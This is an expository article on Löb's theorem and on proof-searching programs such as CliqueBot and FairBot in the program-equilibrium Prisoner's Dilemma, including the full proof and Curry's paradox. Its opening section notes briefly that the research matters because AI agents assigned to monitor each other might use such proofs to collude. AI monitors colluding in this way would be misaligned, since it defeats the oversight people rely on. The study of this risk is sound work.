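# Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs about themselves and each other

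## Programs that read each other's code and search for proofs

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The theorem is that a system that proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Researchers have since applied it to computer programs that read one another's source code before they act. Such a program can search for a proof of what its opponent will do. If the opponent is also searching for a proof, the programs are dealing with proofs about proofs, so the theorem applies. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the field open-source game theory. They include both software agents and human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization,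 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study it because AI agents assigned to monitor one another might use the same methods to collude.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, both use the following payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each pair:

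| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game is "one-shot", so the players meet only once and can't reward or punish each other later. The payoffs already include any damage to a player's reputation.

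Howard traces an old argument for cooperating anyway to Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Two rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students doing the same sum must get the same answer. Each player is therefore choosing between 2 and 1, and should cooperate. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and declined to settle the philosophy behind it. Instead, he replaced the players with computer programs. K. G. Binmore had suggested studying games between players who, in effect, had their own code written on their foreheads.

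In the resulting game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs C or D. The table gives the payoffs. If the players submit p and q, their moves are p(q) and q(p). The programs must halt, or the rules must supply a default move for when they don't. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, suggests counting an endless run as, say, defection.

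Each player now chooses a program, and this choice is itself a game. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named its equilibria. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since no program can make DefectBot cooperate and the best reply to it is to defect. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium outcome, though no longer the only one.

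### CliqueBot, and the trouble with exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that compares its opponent's source code with its own, character by character. CliqueBot cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to another program, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the original game, switching from C to D raised a player's payoff because the opponent's move didn't change, but here the opponent's move depends on the text the player submits.

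Several people found this program independently. Howard called it MIRROR and imagined a tournament with five copies of it and five of a program that always defects, in which every program plays every other once. Each defector scores 9 points, 1 from each of its nine games. Each MIRROR program scores 13, with 2 from each of its four games against copies and 1 from each of its five games against defectors. As his article went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz built his version on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He also proved a much more general theorem, that program equilibria in any game can produce every achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least the amount the others could hold that player down to.

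A program needs its own text for the comparison, but pasting in a copy makes the program longer, so the copy no longer matches it. Howard solved this by writing instructions followed by a quotation of those same instructions. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then continues with that passage in quotation marks. Only the program itself has this form. He printed a version in 37 lines of BASIC. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own source in this way a quine, and the logic below uses the same trick.

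Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs at all, even by a comment, as in Critch's example, or a few extra spaces, as in Howard's. They get 1 each, even though the programs still do exactly the same thing. A CliqueBot in Python will likewise defect against a CliqueBot in C++. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the program "a poor citizen" for this reason.

The requirement that programs be identical can be loosened. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ everywhere else, but the text of those subroutines must still match exactly. One could also give the program a list of approved opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the relevant thinking to the program's author, who must decide in advance which opponents deserve cooperation, and that the program defects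 against any harmless stranger missing from the list.

CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A better program would keep this property but respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

The most obvious way for a program to predict what its opponent will do is to run the opponent's code. Howard noticed that if the opponent does the same, each program runs the other and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes how simulation can be made to work. A program can instead search for a proof about what its opponent will do. FairBot, the central example of this approach, cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Working out what such a program does requires a precise notion of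 proof.

### Proofs and programs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, along with the usual logical vocabulary. Its axioms state elementary facts about these operations and the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens, which takes P and "if P then Q" and yields Q. A simple program can check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

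The formulas of PA refer directly only to numbers, so Kurt Gödel encoded texts as numbers in order to express claims about texts in PA. A text file on a computer is a familiar example of such an encoding, since it is a string of binary digits that can be read as a single large number. Formulas, proofs and programs are all texts, so they all have numbers. The number of a sentence P is usually written ⌜P⌝. The claim "this text is a proof of that sentence" then becomes a relation between two numbers, and PA has a formula for it.

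PA has that formula because, as Critch recalls, every computable function f has a formula in PA that describes it. For each particular input x, PA proves that the formula holds of x and y exactly when y = f(x). Roughly, this works because a run that halts is a finite sequence of steps, each of which PA can verify. So if the program p halts on input q and outputs C, PA proves the sentence "p(q) = C". This holds for any programming language, so the two programs in a game can be written in different ones.

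The guarantee covers only single runs that halt. PA also proves many true generalisations about programs, such as "it outputs D on all inputs", and many true statements that a particular run never halts, but it is not guaranteed to prove all of them.

A program can search for proofs by brute force. Critch, Dennis and Russell give code that goes through every string of characters up to some length in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker. The search succeeds if the checker accepts a string as a proof of the desired sentence. This method is hopelessly slow, but it defines "search for a proof" exactly. Without a length limit, the search finds a proof whenever one exists and runs forever when none does. No program can decide in general whether a sentence is provable. FairBot cooperates or defects according to whether a proof exists at all, so it is not strictly a program,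 as Oesterheld notes of an equivalent definition. It is a mathematical idealisation of programs that search up to a large but finite length.

### ⊢ P and □P

The notation ⊢ P means that PA has a proof of P, which is a claim made from outside PA. The notation □P stands for an ordinary arithmetic sentence in PA's own language, meaning that some number encodes a proof of P. Similarly, □ₖP means that some number encodes a proof of P with at most k symbols.

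From outside PA, ⊢ P holds exactly when □P is true, but only □P can appear as part of other sentences that PA proves. Suppose a program's code tells it to cooperate if it finds a proof of P. Then PA can prove "□P → the program cooperates" from the code alone, whether or not a proof of P exists. If no proof exists, ⊢ P is false, so nothing like this follows from it.

Reasoning with □ rests on three rules, the derivability conditions. Löb stated them in the paper that contains his theorem, as a more convenient form of conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. For all sentences P and Q:

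1. If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. When PA proves P, PA also proves that P is provable. The reason is that checking a given proof is a computation that halts, and PA proves the results of such computations.
2. ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. One puts the two proofs end to end and adds a line of modus ponens.
3. ⊢ □P → □□P. PA proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. The reasoning behind condition 1 is elementary enough for PA to carry it out itself.

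Condition 1 applies only when PA proves P. The truth of P is not enough, so the condition does not mean that PA proves P → □P for every P, though it is easy to misread that way.

### How a sentence can speak of itself

The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma. Let F(x) be any formula with one gap, marked by x, into which one can put a number. The lemma states that there is a sentence ψ such that

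⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

In words, PA proves that ψ holds exactly when ψ's code number has the property that F expresses. So for any property a formula F can express, there is a sentence that amounts to "I have that property".

The proof uses Howard's trick of following a text with its own quotation. Let e be the operation that takes the number n of a formula with one gap, puts n into the gap, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. This kind of substitution is "purely mechanical", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, so e is computable and PA can express it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝), the sentence that results from putting the number of β into the gap in β.

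By the definition of β, the sentence ψ means that e(⌜β⌝) has the property F. The number e(⌜β⌝) is the number of the sentence obtained by putting β's own number into β, which is ψ. PA can verify this computation because it halts, so PA proves that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝), as the lemma requires. No sentence has to contain itself as a part. The same technique lets FairBot's definition refer to FairBot, which is necessary because the definition depends on how an opponent behaves with FairBot.

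When F concerns provability, ψ is a fixed-point sentence, which PA proves equivalent to a statement about ψ's own provability. Gödel's example is a sentence G for which ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". G amounts to "I am not provable".

### Soundness, and three kinds of "no"

A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. Work on proof-based programs assumes that PA is sound, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. Given soundness, a program that cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates is unexploitable, because the opponent does cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell use this argument. Soundness is a claim about PA made from outside PA. The corresponding sentence inside PA, for a given P, is □P → P, which is the sentence Löb's theorem is about.

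Because PA is sound, it proves neither G nor ¬G. If PA proved G, then □G would be true and G, which is equivalent to ¬□G, would be false, but a sound system cannot prove a false sentence. So PA has no proof of G. This means ¬□G is true, so G is true, and PA cannot prove ¬G either. G is another counterexample to P → □P, since G is true and □G is false. It also shows that a system can lack a proof of a sentence without having a proof of its negation.

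Both of these differ from a third case, in which PA proves that P has no proof, written ⊢ ¬□P. Barasz and colleagues give a simple example. Let P be "DefectBot cooperates with X", for any opponent X. PA proves ¬P, because DefectBot's code simply returns D. Since PA is sound, no proof of P exists. Yet PA does not prove ¬□P. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof amounts to proving that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove ¬□P.

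As a consequence, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and anyone who trusts PA can see this. PA's inability to prove it is consistent with the earlier fact about halting computations, because an unlimited search for a nonexistent proof never halts.

A search limited to proofs of at most k symbols always halts, so if P has no proof within the limit, PA proves ¬□ₖP. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the proof of ¬□ₖP may itself be longer than k symbols, in which case a program searching with the same limit will not find it.

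## What Löb's theorem says and why it holds

Gödel's sentence G amounts to "I am not provable", and a sound system cannot prove it. In June 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The diagonal lemma also yields a sentence H that amounts to "I am provable":

⊢ H ↔ □H.

Henkin wanted to know whether the system proves H.

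PA cannot prove G because G would then be false, but this argument does not carry over to H. H is true exactly when PA proves it, so PA can either prove H or fail to prove it without proving a falsehood. We can quickly exclude only the option that PA proves ¬H, because PA would then also prove ¬□H, and therefore its own consistency, which is impossible. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, think Henkin probably noticed this, because he asked only whether the sentence was provable or "independent", meaning that the system proves neither it nor its negation.

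Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of the numbers of provable sentences and of no other numbers. Some of these formulas make H provable and others make it refutable. Henkin suggested a simple one that makes it refutable, "x is provable and x ≠ t". A trick like the one in the diagonal lemma lets us choose t to be the number of the sentence "t is provable and t ≠ t". This sentence applies the formula to its own number, and PA refutes it because t ≠ t is false. The formula still meets Kreisel's condition, since it differs from ordinary provability only on this sentence, which PA doesn't prove.

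In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that such formulas do not express provability, even if they hold of the same sentences. His question was still open for the standard formula. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered it by showing that PA proves H. Löb's argument works for every provability formula that satisfies the three derivability conditions. According to Halbach and Visser, Kreisel's refutable example fails the second condition.

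The first version of Löb's paper dealt only with H. A referee suggested stating the result for an arbitrary sentence P, and logicians now call that general statement Löb's theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

### The rule and its internal form

For every sentence P,

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem immediately answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, and hence □H → H, so by the theorem PA proves H. The same argument applies to any sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability, however one constructs it. All such sentences are therefore provable in PA, which makes them equivalent in PA to 0 = 0.

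In this form the theorem is a rule about PA, stated from outside. If PA has a proof of one sentence, it also has a proof of another. PA can prove a version of the rule itself:

⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P", then PA can prove P. This internal form is a single arithmetical sentence for each P, so further proofs can use it as a step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared as a principle of modal logic in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

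### The proof, line by line

Let F(x) be the formula "if the sentence with number x is provable, then P". The diagonal lemma, applied to F(x), gives a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → P, so Ψ amounts to "if I am provable, then P". The lemma does not guarantee that Ψ is true or provable.

Löb began by observing that a proof of Ψ would lead to a proof of P. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P, PA also proves □Ψ → P. PA can verify the proof of Ψ, so it proves □Ψ as well, and by modus ponens it proves P. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □Ψ → □P. The first seven lines below give the details and hold for any P.

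1. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma. Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P".
2. ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → P), which is one direction of line 1. If Ψ holds and Ψ is provable, then P.
3. ⊢ □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)), from line 2 by condition 1. PA has proved line 2, so it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), from line 3 by condition 2. If Ψ is provable, then so is the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P".
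5. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), from line 4 by condition 2 again. If Ψ is provable, and it is provable that Ψ is provable, then P is provable.
6. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by condition 3. If Ψ is provable, then it is provable that Ψ is provable.
7. ⊢ □Ψ → □P, from lines 5 and 6. If Ψ is provable, then P is provable.

The theorem's hypothesis comes in at line 8.

8. ⊢ □P → P, by hypothesis. If P is provable, then P.
9. ⊢ □Ψ → P, from lines 7 and 8. If Ψ is provable, then P.
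10. ⊢ Ψ, from line 9 and the other direction of line 1. Line 9 is the very sentence to which Ψ is equivalent, so in proving line 9 PA has proved Ψ.
11. ⊢ □Ψ, from line 10 by condition 1. PA proves that Ψ is provable.
12. ⊢ P, from lines 9 and 11 by modus ponens.

Line 9 states what would follow if Ψ were provable, but PA proves it without assuming that Ψ is provable. The proof of line 9 then yields a proof of Ψ, which satisfies the condition in line 9, so the argument is not circular. Given a proof of □P → P, one can follow the twelve lines to write out a proof of P.

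The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the proof in the same twelve lines. Most of the work is in proving condition 3, which takes about a dozen pages for PA. The textbook refers readers to chapter 2 of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) for the details.

Halbach and Visser derive the internal form by applying the rule to the internal form itself. Let Q be the sentence □(□P → P) → □P. By the rule, PA proves Q if it proves □Q → Q. So suppose, reasoning inside PA, that □Q and □(□P → P) both hold. The goal is to derive □P.

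- Condition 3 turns □(□P → P) into □□(□P → P).
- Q is an implication from □(□P → P) to □P. Since Q and its premise are both provable, condition 2 gives □□P.
- □P → P is provable by assumption, and □P is provable by the previous step. Condition 2 gives □P.

So PA proves □Q → Q, and the rule gives ⊢ Q.

The internal form also implies the rule. If ⊢ □P → P, then condition 1 gives ⊢ □(□P → P), the internal form gives ⊢ □P, and modus ponens with the original hypothesis gives ⊢ P. Dick de Jongh found that the internal form makes condition 3 redundant, since applying it to "P and □P" and using the other two conditions yields □P → □□P.

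### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Since ⊥ is false, "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥" is just another way of writing "⊥ is not provable", so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of P therefore becomes:

if ⊢ ¬□⊥, then ⊢ ⊥.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. PA also proves the internal form of this theorem, □¬□⊥ → □⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, so PA proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

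Gödel described this case in a 1933 article, long before Löb's paper. He remarked that the principle □(□P → P) fails for provability in any formal system containing arithmetic, giving the false sentence 0 ≠ 0 as his example. If the system proved □(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0, it would prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the failure from contradictions to every sentence the system does not prove.

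Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P but does not prove P. Then the system PA + ¬P is consistent, because if ¬P led to a contradiction, PA would prove P. In this system, ¬P and □P → P together give ¬□P, which means that PA does not prove P. The system can also prove that PA fails to prove P exactly when PA + ¬P is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so PA must prove P. Many people find this version easier to remember, but it proceeds by contradiction, while the argument with Ψ shows how to build the proof of P.

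### What a consistent system cannot prove about its own proofs

Equivalently, if PA does not prove P, it does not prove □P → P either. Yudkowsky (2020) gives two examples in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, an illustrated proof he first posted in 2008. In the first, if PA proved "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that PA never proves 1 + 2 = 5, because 1 + 2 is not 5. But by Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 1 + 2 = 5. The second example is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. If PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is correct", it would also prove the conjecture.

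If PA proves P, it also proves □P → P, because a provable sentence follows from anything. For example, PA proves "If PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" simply because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □P → P only when it proves P.

For some sentences P, we can see directly why PA, if consistent, cannot prove □P → P. If PA proves ¬P, as it does when P is 1 + 2 = 5, then □P → P is equivalent to ¬□P, and so to the consistency of PA. If P is Gödel's sentence G, then □G → G is equivalent to G itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems already show that a consistent PA can prove neither its own consistency nor G. Löb's theorem also covers the remaining sentences, including those, like Goldbach's conjecture, whose status in PA is unknown.

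This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA accepts □P → P for every P. If PA proves P, then P is true because PA is sound. If PA does not prove P, then □P is false and the conditional holds automatically. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because it relies on the soundness of PA as a whole. PA has no formula that defines truth, so no single sentence of PA can express that everything PA proves is true.

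One could add the missing conditionals to PA as new axioms. The enlarged system proves □P → P for every P, and it is sound if PA is. But □ still refers to proofs in PA. The enlarged system has more proofs, so it needs its own provability formula, □′. Löb's theorem applies to □′ too, so the enlarged system proves □′P → P only when it proves P. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same pattern for consistency statements added to set theory. Each addition produces a stronger system that cannot prove its own consistency, even when the sequence continues into the infinite ordinals. Yudkowsky suggested that self-modifying AIs might have a problem of this kind if they could not trust the assertions of a proof system equivalent to their own.

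Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about itself, but it also gives a method of proof: to prove P in PA, it is enough to prove □P → P there. This is little help with Goldbach's conjecture, because there is no obvious way to prove the implication without first proving the conjecture. But if P describes the behaviour of a program that acts on the proofs it finds, □P → P may follow directly from the program's code.

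### Curry's paradox

Löb's proof closely resembles an argument that appears to prove any claim. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose K is true. Then what K states holds, so if K is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that K is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if K is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is K, so K is true. Therefore Santa Claus exists.

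The conclusion could have been any other sentence. This is Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Löb and Peter Geach were the first to give versions that rely only on truth, both in 1955. Löb put his at the end of the paper on Henkin's problem, again at the referee's suggestion, and noted that the argument never uses the word "not". The liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", depends on negation. Gödel had started from a known paradox about truth and obtained a theorem about provability, whereas Löb's theorem came first and led to the paradox. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quote Johan van Benthem, who called this a "strange anti-parallel".

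K and Ψ have the same form, with "true" in K and "provable" in Ψ. The paradoxical argument moves freely between "K is true" and K, but PA cannot always move from □Ψ to Ψ. Suppose □Ψ. Concluding Ψ requires □Ψ → Ψ, which PA does not prove unless it proves P. From □Ψ, PA can only derive □(□Ψ → P) and then, using □□Ψ, □P. This is line 7 of the proof. Getting from □P to P requires □P → P, which PA proves only for sentences P that it already proves, so the argument does not prove that Santa Claus exists.

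Suppose PA had a formula for truth, that is, a formula T such that ⊢ T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma would then produce a sentence like K inside PA, and the reasoning in the paradox would let PA prove every sentence in its language. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula. Logicians credit this result to Alfred Tarski.

In the journal *Inference*, the philosopher Graham Priest (2021) objects to this standard account. He points out that the two arguments use the same rules of logic. Most logicians accept those rules, so they blame the paradox on the principle that "A is true" is always equivalent to A, and hold that some instances of this principle are not true. But Priest argues that every instance of □P → P is true, and that an axiom system for arithmetic should be able to prove the truths of arithmetic. If a system proved all these instances without proving everything,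 some step of Löb's proof would have to fail in it.

Systems of this kind exist, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply every other sentence, and modus ponens is not generally valid. They prove every true sentence of arithmetic and every instance of □P → P, but it is not known whether they prove H. They also prove both G and ¬G, one of which must be false, so a proof no longer guarantees truth and FairBot might become exploitable.

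### A rule, not an implication

It is tempting to summarise Löb's theorem as "if □P implies P, then P" and to write this as

(□P → P) → P.

PA does not prove (□P → P) → P for every P, because the formula is false for many P. For example, let P be 2 = 1. Since PA is sound, it does not prove 2 = 1, so □P is false and □P → P is true. But P is false, so the formula has a true premise and a false conclusion. The formula is therefore false, and a sound system cannot prove it.

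In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y is equivalent to "X or Y". The mistaken formula therefore means "P is provable or P is true", or equivalently, "if P has no proof, then P is true". That is absurd as a general principle, although it holds for some sentences. PA proves it for Gödel's sentence G, because G is equivalent in PA to "G is not provable", so the formula becomes "G is provable or G is not provable".

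Yudkowsky turned the mistake into a puzzle in his original blog post, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. The puzzle uses the deduction theorem, which says that if one can derive F from an assumption H, then one can prove H → F without the assumption. Löb's theorem appears to derive P from □P → P. The deduction theorem then appears to give (□P → P) → P, which would imply that every sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would have to be true that 2 = 1. Yudkowsky asked readers to find the exact flaw.

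Several of them answered that the deduction theorem does not apply. It requires a derivation of P in PA together with the extra assumption □P → P, whereas Löb's theorem covers only the case where PA itself proves □P → P. The cartoon presents the proof in ten steps that all look like ordinary steps inside PA, and Yudkowsky insisted that a full answer must name the one that fails when □P → P is only an assumption.

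We can find the illegitimate step by running the proof again under that assumption. Lines 1 to 7 above are theorems of PA, so they remain valid. Line 8 is now the assumption. Lines 9 and 10 follow from it, and line 10 gives Ψ. Line 11 then applies condition 1 to Ψ to get □Ψ, which is illegitimate because condition 1 applies only to sentences that PA proves without assumptions, and here Ψ depends on line 8. In the cartoon, the same failure occurs at step 8, where Yudkowsky applies condition 1 to □Ψ → P. A reader who reworked the proof in the comments got stuck there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provability logic in general allows a box in front of a derived formula only if the derivation uses no assumptions.

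In the puzzle's example, 2 = 1, adding the assumption □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1 to PA is the same as adding the axiom that PA is consistent, so the result is PA+1. This system proves Ψ. It also proves that *PA+1* proves Ψ, but line 12 requires that *PA* prove Ψ, and PA does not. PA+1 is sound if PA is, so even with the added assumption it does not prove 2 = 1.

Other misplacements of the box are easy to make, and some readers of the post proposed (□P → P) → □P as the correct version. The four candidates compare as follows, assuming that PA is sound:

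| Formula | True for every P? | Does PA prove it for every P? |
|---|---|---|
| □(□P → P) → □P | Yes | Yes |
| □(□P → P) → P | Yes | No |
| (□P → P) → □P | No | No |
| (□P → P) → P | No | No |

The formula (□P → P) → □P is false when P is 2 = 1, and also when P is G, which is true but has no proof. The formula □(□P → P) → P is true for every P, because if PA proves □P → P then it proves P, and PA is sound, so what it proves is true. But PA cannot prove this formula for every P. When P is ⊥, the formula states that PA does not prove its own consistency. This implies that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so PA cannot prove the formula in this case.

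## How two FairBots prove that they will cooperate

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. In pseudocode, with X for the opponent's program:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot refers to itself here by the same trick as Howard's program. PA can verify what the code does, so for every opponent X,

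⊢ FairBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C).

When X is another FairBot, both programs cooperate, because Löb's theorem shows that for each one there is a proof that it cooperates. This is hard to tell from the code, since each program cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Levine notes that this looks like an infinite regress, and Duclaux and colleagues add that one might therefore expect defection, since no finite proof could contain the whole regress. Mutual defection would also fit the code, because both programs return D if neither proof exists.

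### Two copies of the same program

Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If the programs are copies, they make the same move, so P amounts to FairBot(FairBot) = C. Putting FairBot in place of X in the equivalence above gives

⊢ P ↔ □P.

Like Henkin's sentence H, the statement P that FairBot cooperates with FairBot is equivalent in PA to its own provability. So PA proves □P → P. This follows from FairBot's code, because if a proof of P exists, the search finds it and the program returns C. PA can prove this without settling whether such a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both FairBots find a proof of P and cooperate.

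A finite proof can avoid the regress by using the sentence Ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem, which here amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose Ψ had a proof. PA could then prove that Ψ is provable, and combining this with Ψ would give a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each program would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both FairBots cooperate, which is Ψ itself. This reasoning proves Ψ without tracing a run of either program, and mutual cooperation follows.

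### Two FairBots with different code

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two programs in this argument are the same. They give another version that doesn't depend on it. Suppose one player writes FairBot₁ in Python and the other writes FairBot₂ in C++. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The code of the two programs gives

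⊢ A ↔ □B and ⊢ B ↔ □A.

P is now the sentence "A and B", and the argument takes four lines.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, from the code. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2. If it is provable that both cooperate, both cooperate.
4. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

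PA therefore proves B, so FairBot₁ finds a proof that FairBot₂ cooperates and returns C. PA also proves A, so FairBot₂ returns C as well, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would defect against each other.

Line 1 contains everything that PA has to prove about the two programs. The only fact PA needs about FairBot₂ is □A → B, meaning that FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. PA doesn't have to prove the converse, B → □A, or that FairBot₂'s proofs lead only to true conclusions, or that FairBot₂ is unexploitable. FairBot₂ could therefore be any program for which PA can prove □A → B from its code.

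For example, an opponent might use heuristics to find proofs faster. The discussion under Vladimir Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers this case. It is enough to prove that the opponent either cooperates or goes on to an exhaustive search, without proving that the heuristics are any good. But if the opponent's code is so obscure that PA can't prove □A → B, the argument fails at line 1, even if the opponent would have behaved like FairBot.

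### Different proof systems

The two programs can also search for proofs in different formal systems. If FairBot₁ uses a system S₁ and FairBot₂ uses S₂, the code gives □₁B → A and □₂A → B, where □₁ and □₂ stand for provability in S₁ and S₂. Barasz and colleagues state that the programs cooperate if there is a system S to which Löb's theorem applies, S₁ and S₂ both prove everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do.

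We can then repeat the argument inside S. If S proves "A and B", then S₁ proves B and S₂ proves A, so both programs cooperate. S can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem S proves "A and B". S₁ and S₂ also prove "A and B", so each FairBot finds the proof it needs in its own system.

S₁ and S₂ may even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both include all of PA, so PA can serve as S, and the two FairBots cooperate.

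### Why the FairBots do not prove that they will defect

The same argument would work for defection if PA could prove □Q → Q, where Q is the sentence "both FairBots defect". Löb's theorem would then give a proof of Q.

Suppose there is a proof of Q. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, so finding a proof of Q does not by itself make it defect. A proof of Q would rule out a proof of cooperation if PA were known to be consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot derive Q from □Q. PA also proves that Q is false, which makes □Q → Q equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

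FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it doesn't act on proofs of defection, so only a prediction of cooperation can be self-fulfilling. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot's "positive criterion for action". If a program instead defected on finding a proof that its opponent would defect, the prediction of defection would be self-fulfilling.

### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

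The proof that FairBot is unexploitable takes two lines. Suppose FairBot cooperates with X.

1. FairBot returned C, so by its code PA proves X(FairBot) = C.
2. PA is sound, so X(FairBot) = C is true, and X cooperates.

Only line 2 uses soundness. Levine points out that PA need not be sound in general for this, as long as what it proves about the programs' outputs is true. The result that two FairBots cooperate doesn't use soundness. FairBot₁ returns C because a proof of B exists, and FairBot₂ returns C because a proof of A exists.

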